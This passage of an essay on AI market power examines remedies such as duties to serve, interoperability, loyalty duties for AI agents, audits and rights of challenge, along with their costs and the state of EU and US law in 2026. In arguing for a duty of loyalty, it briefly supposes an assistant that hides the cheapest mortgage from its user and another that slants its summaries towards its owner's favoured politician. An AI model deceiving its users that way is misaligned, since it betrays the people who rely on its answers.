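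Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal-treatment rules harder to enforce than separation, partly because a customer may be afraid to complain about a supplier it needs. But equal-treatment rules do more than separation to address domination, because they limit what a company may do to a customer even if the company stays enormous and has no competitors.

Equal-treatment rules would do little for a historian studying extremist propaganda, because all five companies refuse everyone who wants to work on it. To help her, a legislature would have to list lawful uses that companies must allow. A duty to serve would also need exceptions, because without them Anthropic would have to sell its best hacking model to anyone who could pay. If the company decides what is too dangerous to sell, it regains much of the discretion that the duty was meant to remove.

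The duty might also weaken a company's threat to leave a country whose laws it dislikes, but only a little, because the company could usually close its business there altogether.

### Easier switching and loyal agents

Telephone customers once lost their numbers when they changed providers. Regulators made the companies transfer numbers and connect calls to one another's networks, so a customer could leave a large provider and still call its customers. The nearest equivalent for AI is a common interface that lets the same software send requests to any developer's model.

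A common interface might cut the insurer's switching bill from $400,000 to $150,000. The rival model would still be worth $200,000 less to the insurer, so its total exit cost would fall from $600,000 to $350,000. The hospital would save a smaller share, because most of its bill is for safety checks that no interface can do.

Interfaces may matter most for agents, which are harder to leave than chatbots. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, examines the danger that a few companies will control the agents people use for shopping, news and public services. Von Thun (2026), who co-wrote the report, argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that models are becoming interchangeable, so developers are looking for other ways to keep customers. The largest companies can connect their agents to products people already use. *The Next Big Tech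 Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft.

Von Thun says the market for agents is still competitive, and wants governments to act before that changes. The Open Markets report recommends that governments stop large companies from favouring their own agents, require interoperability, ban invasive surveillance, and make agents act in the interests of their users rather than their owners.

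The last of these, a duty of loyalty, would protect people who never switch. The assistant that hid the cheapest mortgage would breach it, and so would one that slanted its summaries towards a politician its owner liked. A breach would be hard to prove, because the user would have to find out what the assistant had left out. The duty would also protect only the user. In the warehouse case the user is the employer, so the job applicant would get no protection from it.

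Sharing can go too far. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that competitors might have to train a common model while each keeps its own data, a method called federated learning. New companies could then compete without a huge store of data. But every company that used the common model would share its faults, as the hospitals did when they all relied on one system to check prescriptions.

### Audit and the right to challenge

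An outside audit checks a company's conduct against a standard. It can find tampering in a model, or compare thousands of answers to see whether an assistant treats two candidates alike. But an audit doesn't make a clinic less dependent on its supplier, and it restrains the supplier only if somebody can act on a bad result.

An auditor can also have a strong reason to please the firm that pays it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Arthur Andersen approved accounts that proved badly misleading. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditors, though auditors who all use the same tests may miss the same fault.

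A right to challenge, like the one the job applicant needed, lets a person outside the dispute overturn a single decision. Of the measures in the table, it does the most to limit the company's rule-making power, because the company no longer has the final say on how its rules apply. If the legislature also wrote some of the rules, the company would lose some control over their content as well.

Users could get even more control by owning the company. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that many American businesses, such as the farm company Land O'Lakes, are cooperatives, which belong to the people who buy from them, supply them or work for them. They imagine a model governed by its users, or one in which people earn a stake by contributing data. This would answer the members' complaints, but the job applicant would still be an outsider unless the cooperative gave her a vote.

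### The cost of limiting large firms

Training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. This is the basis of the strongest economic objection to a break-up:

cost per subscriber = training cost ÷ number of subscribers + cost of serving each one

In this invented market of 100 million subscribers, serving each one costs $50 a year:

| Developers | Subscribers each | Training cost each | Yearly cost per subscriber |
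|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | $10 billion | $150 |
| 5 | 20 million | $10 billion | $550 |
| 5 | 20 million | $2 billion | $150, for worse models |

Splitting the company makes everyone pay $400 more or accept a worse product. Safety work is similar, because five companies that each test for the same biological dangers do the same work five times. If they share the original company's safety budget, each can do only a fifth as much.

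Hovenkamp adds that people will invest less in ambitious projects if success leads to a break-up. He also thinks separation can destroy useful products. If platforms could not sell their own goods, Microsoft could not offer Office and Nintendo could not make Mario games. Large organisations sometimes exist because they save everyone trouble. American broadcasters, for example, buy one licence from a music pool instead of bargaining with thousands of songwriters. Breaking up the pools would reduce concentration but leave most songwriters and broadcasters worse off.

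The objection is strong against a break-up but weak against most of the other measures, which leave the company's scale intact. It also assumes that the market needs one or two giants. *Agentic Commerce* (2026), an article in the German trade publication etailment, reports research by the economist Mert Demirer and others which finds that the number of commercial models is growing, prices are falling fast and no single model is best at everything. Several companies already pay to train similar models, and customers still get cheap AI. But prices that investors subsidise may not last.

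Rules can also raise costs enough to shut out small companies. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, compares AI with medicine, where the expense of clinical trials protects large drug companies from small ones. A $5 million audit would be a minor expense for Google but would put a ten-person company out of business. Lawmakers can exempt developers below a certain size, but any small company with a very dangerous model should still have to be audited.

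Frazier wants more frontier developers, and he expects customers who care about safety to reward the careful ones. He concedes that more developers may also make theft and loss of control more likely. To reduce wasted effort, he proposes publicly supported joint research on problems such as alignment, modelled on Sematech, a consortium of American chip companies founded in 1987.

### How much each complaint could justify

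In the hypothetical market, breaking one developer into five equally good ones costs $40 billion a year. Whether that is too much depends on which objection the breakup is meant to address.

An ordinary business can estimate the risk of depending on a supplier in dollars. If there is a 2% chance each year that a supplier will exploit the insurer's whole $600,000 exit cost, the insurer's expected loss is about $12,000 a year. It can spend that on preparing a second supplier, and it has little reason to want everyone else to pay for a break-up. Patients cannot insure themselves against their hospital's choice of model. Protecting their lives could justify spending much more, but long notice periods and a tested backup would probably protect them for less than $40 billion.

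Domination can't be priced this way, because Pettit's objection holds even if the expected loss is zero. Societies still accept burdens to protect against it. For example, police often need a judge's permission to search a house, even though most officers who ask have good grounds. How much of a burden people should accept depends on what the power could affect and how much control they gain over it. Protection against power over medical treatment justifies a larger burden than protection against power over holiday photographs. Spending $40 billion to replace one uncontrolled company with five may give people less control than a good contract law would.

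The complaint about rule-making is inexpensive to answer, at least in part. If users brought a million appeals a year and each cost $50 to decide, that would cost $50 million, or about 17 cents for each of 300 million users. Even someone who finds the complaint only mildly persuasive could accept that cost. Political influence could justify expensive measures if concentration clearly caused it, but there is little evidence that it does. That evidence supports inexpensive measures, including campaign-finance law, much better than it supports a break-up.

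Reducing catastrophic risk could justify almost any of these sums, though a break-up might raise the risk instead. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $40 billion a year would be worth spending to prevent about 3,000 deaths a year. Cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by 0.3 percentage points would prevent that many on average.

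High prices also cause harm beyond inefficiency. Someone who could pay $150 but not $550 would lose access to the model. If courts and employers had come to expect work that requires such a model, she would also lose some of her freedom.

### The law in late 2026

Competition authorities have studied AI partnerships more often than they have stopped them. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that cloud companies had obtained consultation and exclusivity rights from the developers they funded, but the report did not order any changes. Two months later, Britain's competition authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. A US judge went further in September 2025, in a case about Google's search monopoly. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but banned exclusive deals to distribute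 its Gemini app.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets stronger rules for large digital platforms, but they mostly don't cover AI models themselves. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* explains that the law lists cloud services but not foundation models. The law can still affect agents indirectly, for example by making the owner of an operating system give rival agents the same technical access as its own. After a review that ended in April 2026, the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the list (Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*). The Commission has opened three investigations into cloud computing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Digital Markets Act ramps up investigations into cloud and search practices*. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has examined agents separately in its *Opinion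 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*.

General competition law fills part of the gap. In its new guidelines of September 2026, the Commission treats a platform's favouring of its own products as a distinct kind of abuse. It also warns that a dominant company may break the law by restricting an interface it built for others, even if those others could manage without it (Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026)). But a company with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to count as dominant. Frazier put OpenAI's share of the consumer market at about 60% in January, so OpenAI might count as dominant there. Anthropic might not be dominant in any market, although a hospital could depend on it completely.

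The WhatsApp order gave Meta five working days to comply, and the Commission had not used this emergency power since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Disobedience could cost Meta up to 10% of its yearly revenue. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's claim that rivals did not need WhatsApp (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta said it would appeal.

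The EU's AI Act applies to the models directly. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require changes. It can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission, but it does not have to take their side. The Act gives a public body enforceable control over powerful private developers, but it does not set prices or guarantee anyone access.

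Individuals have the strongest rights under Europe's older data protection law. Since 2018, people have been able to contest an important decision made solely by a machine and have a human review it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A warehouse applicant in Lyon could make the same argument about her score. An applicant in Ohio could use American laws against discrimination, but only if she had grounds to suspect it.

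Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, turns outside audits from a promise into a legal duty. This duty is harder to abandon than Anthropic's pledge to pause, because only the legislature can repeal it. But it gives control to whoever is allowed to read the findings and punish a failure. An audit of a company's safety practices also does not review its decision to close someone's account.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but did not. Users could not bring that case, and a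 company could avoid it by announcing that it was leaving the accord.

None of these laws clearly helps the historian. If a social network removes a European user's post, the user can take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision does not bind the network. But that right concerns platforms that publish what users write, and her complaint is about a model that will not translate a pamphlet.
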